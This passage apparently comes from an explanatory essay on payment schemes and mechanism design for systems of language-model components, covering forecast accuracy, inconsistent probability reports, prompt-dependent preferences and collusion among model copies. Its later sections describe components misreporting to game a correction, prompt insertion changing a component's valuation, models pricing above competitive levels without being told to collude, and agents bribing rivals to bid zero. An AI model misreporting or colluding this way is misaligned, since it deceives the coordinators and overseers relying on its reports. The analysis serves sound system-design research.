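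Fradkin and Krishnan tried to improve the forecasts by adding a summary of the model's results on the other problems to the prompt. The average stated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, and the mean squared error fell from 0.184 to 0.169. But the forecasts were still slightly less accurate than always stating the average success rate, and average profits hardly changed. The summary corrected the models' general level of confidence, but their forecasts still didn't distinguish the problems they would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

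A payment for honesty is meant to obtain that second kind of knowledge. The coordinator can itself keep a record of past results, so a component that only repeats its record adds nothing. In a live test on 50 of the problems, Fradkin and Krishnan assigned work according to the six models' stated chances and prices. Two runs of this system solved 29 and 23 problems, and a version in which a single model read the problems and assigned the work directly solved 27. With so much variation between runs, the test provides no evidence that the bids contained anything the central model lacked.

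Better self-knowledge could also have helped only to a limited extent. With better tools than the live test allowed, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 problems, and choosing the best of the six models for each problem would have solved 42. Paying for honest estimates is more useful when components differ more in ability or cost.

### Separate estimates that contradict one another

Honest estimates may also be inconsistent with one another. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, asked four specialists about the largest stock-market flotation of a US AI start-up in 2026. Each estimated the probability that the company would come from one of four sectors: infrastructure, model developers, applications or everything else. Exactly one sector must be correct, so the four probabilities should have added up to 1, but they added up to 2.50. No specialist knew that the others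 were answering parts of the same question.

Kotawala measures the inconsistency as the distance from the reported numbers to the nearest set that could all be true together. When the probabilities should add up to 1, this distance is their sum's excess over 1 divided by the square root of the number of outcomes, so here it is $1.5/\sqrt{4}$, or 0.75. Across four models and 1,876 groups of related questions, 33% to 94% of groups had some inconsistency, depending on how the questions were related. Kotawala also proves that consistency within each component guarantees consistency overall only if no logical relation links one component's questions to another's.

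Before the result was known, paying each specialist a Brier score wouldn't reveal that the reports were inconsistent, because each score depends on only one report. Three attempts to fix the inconsistency with language models also failed or made things worse: giving the specialists search results, telling them how the questions were related, and having another model combine the answers. The coordinator can do better with a simple calculation that replaces the reports with the nearest consistent set, here usually by subtracting the same amount from each. The coordinator has to know how the questions are related, but if the true probabilities satisfy the assumed relations, the calculation always brings the reports closer to the true probabilities.

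The correction can give specialists a reason to misreport if the coordinator pays them based on their corrected reports. Suppose one specialist estimates its sector's chance at 0.55, and the other three each report 0.60. If it reports 0.55, the four reports total 2.35, and the correction lowers its report to about 0.21. If it reports 1.00, the total is 2.80, and the correction lowers its report to exactly 0.55. A specialist that predicts this will report 1.00. To avoid the problem, the coordinator can score the original reports and use the corrected ones only for its decision, as long as the specialists have no stake in that decision.

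Pivot charges are harder to combine with such a correction because a higher report from one specialist would lower the numbers attributed to all the others. This causes the same problem as component 2's report on the locked door.

### Preferences that depend on the prompt

A language model may prefer different outcomes under different prompts. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that VCG fails for such agents. Its theorem is that for any payment scheme, there is some assignment of prompts under which truthful reporting is not a dominant strategy for at least one agent.

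The proof takes an agent that prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $a'$ under its actual prompt, and would prefer $a'$ under another. It then considers what happens if the agent reports the preferences it would have had under the other prompt, so that the coordinator switches from $a$ to $a'$. Let $D$ be how much more the agent values $a$ under its actual prompt, and $H$ how much more the other agents together value $a$. The agent loses $D$ by the switch. Its pivot charge rises by $H$, because the others get that much less. The agent's payoff therefore changes by

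$$-(D+H).$$

The coordinator chose $a$ after an honest report because it had the highest total value, so $D+H$ can't be negative and the component can't gain by lying.

Guo reaches the opposite conclusion because the proof reverses the sign of the charge, so that it falls by $H$. Suppose room A is worth 1 to one component and 5 to the others, and room B is worth nothing to anyone. If the component lies to send the robot to B, VCG charges it 5 for the harm it does, but with Guo's sign the coordinator would pay it 5. The error has nothing to do with prompts, since only one prompt is in force throughout the argument and the other is used only to choose the lie. If the proof were correct, it would also show that VCG fails for people with perfectly stable preferences, which contradicts Groves's result.

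VCG is truthful for any fixed valuation, so its usefulness here depends on whose valuation the coordinator wants and whether that valuation stays fixed long enough. If an outside firm writes its agent's prompt, the firm's valuation counts, and the firm does best with a prompt that makes the agent report what outcomes are worth to the firm. If the system's designer writes the prompt, the wording defines the component's objective, and careless wording makes the component truthfully report a valuation the designer didn't intend.

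If the prompt changes between the report and the outcome, the value the component reported no longer applies, and no payment at the time of the report could have prevented this. Someone who can insert text into the prompt can also change the component's valuation, and VCG will then optimize for the altered one. In both cases, the remedy is to control the prompt.

Prompts can also change how well a model plays, even when they don't change the best report. When Zhu and colleagues told the models to bid as if they were risk-averse, the average error rose from \$3.20 to \$4.71, even though bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy whatever one's attitude to risk.

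Guo's measurements suggest that poor play is a larger problem than unstable preferences. In simple games, four older models failed to choose the best available strategy in 11% to 19% of cases, even when finding it took no more than two steps of reasoning. Guo estimates that changing the prompt would reverse a model's preferences in only 1.5% to 3.1% of cases. The thesis recommends obviously strategy-proof mechanisms, and the improvement Zhu and colleagues found with a rising price supports this advice for weaker models. But the advice isn't always practical. In Shah and colleagues' version of that auction, GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy at the start but recorded no bids because it never completed the series of decisions.

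### Copies of the same model

The usual proofs cover only one component misreporting at a time, so they may not apply to copies of one model. The copies have the same weights and often the same data, so whatever makes one misreport may affect all of them at once, even without communication.

Even simple learning agents can synchronize their bids. When Kolumbus and Nisan ran two identical agents with equal values in the first-price auction for two slots, the agents bid almost the same amount throughout. At equilibrium, they would have chosen their bids independently, and the auctioneer would have received 33% of the total value. It received 31%, so the effect on revenue was small.

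The auctions that Shah and colleagues ran give some evidence about whether language models coordinate, because copies of a single model bid against one another in each auction. Three copies of GPT-5-mini would have paid lower prices if they had all bid low, but they bid almost exactly their values. Copies of GPT-4o did bid low, but GPT-4o bids low under every payment rule, so a mistaken plan is a more likely explanation than coordination. However, these were single auctions in which the bidders couldn't communicate or return a favour later. Guo cites research in which language models charged more than competitive prices without being told to collude, and other research in which they punished their partners in repeated games.

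Side payments make collusion much easier. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (2024) studies learning agents that can promise one another payments that depend on their bids. In a second-price auction, the agent with the highest value can offer each rival a tiny sum for bidding zero. The rivals would have lost anyway and have no other reason to prefer one losing bid to another, so they learn to bid zero and the first agent wins for almost nothing. The paper proves that the auction without such payments is therefore unstable, whichever regret-minimising algorithms the agents use.

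An accuracy score makes this kind of bribe more expensive. If a component's estimate is 0.50, reporting 0 lowers its expected Brier score by 0.25, so with a weight of 1 on the score, a rival would have to pay it more than 0.25 each time. Copies that belong to the same owner don't need bribes.
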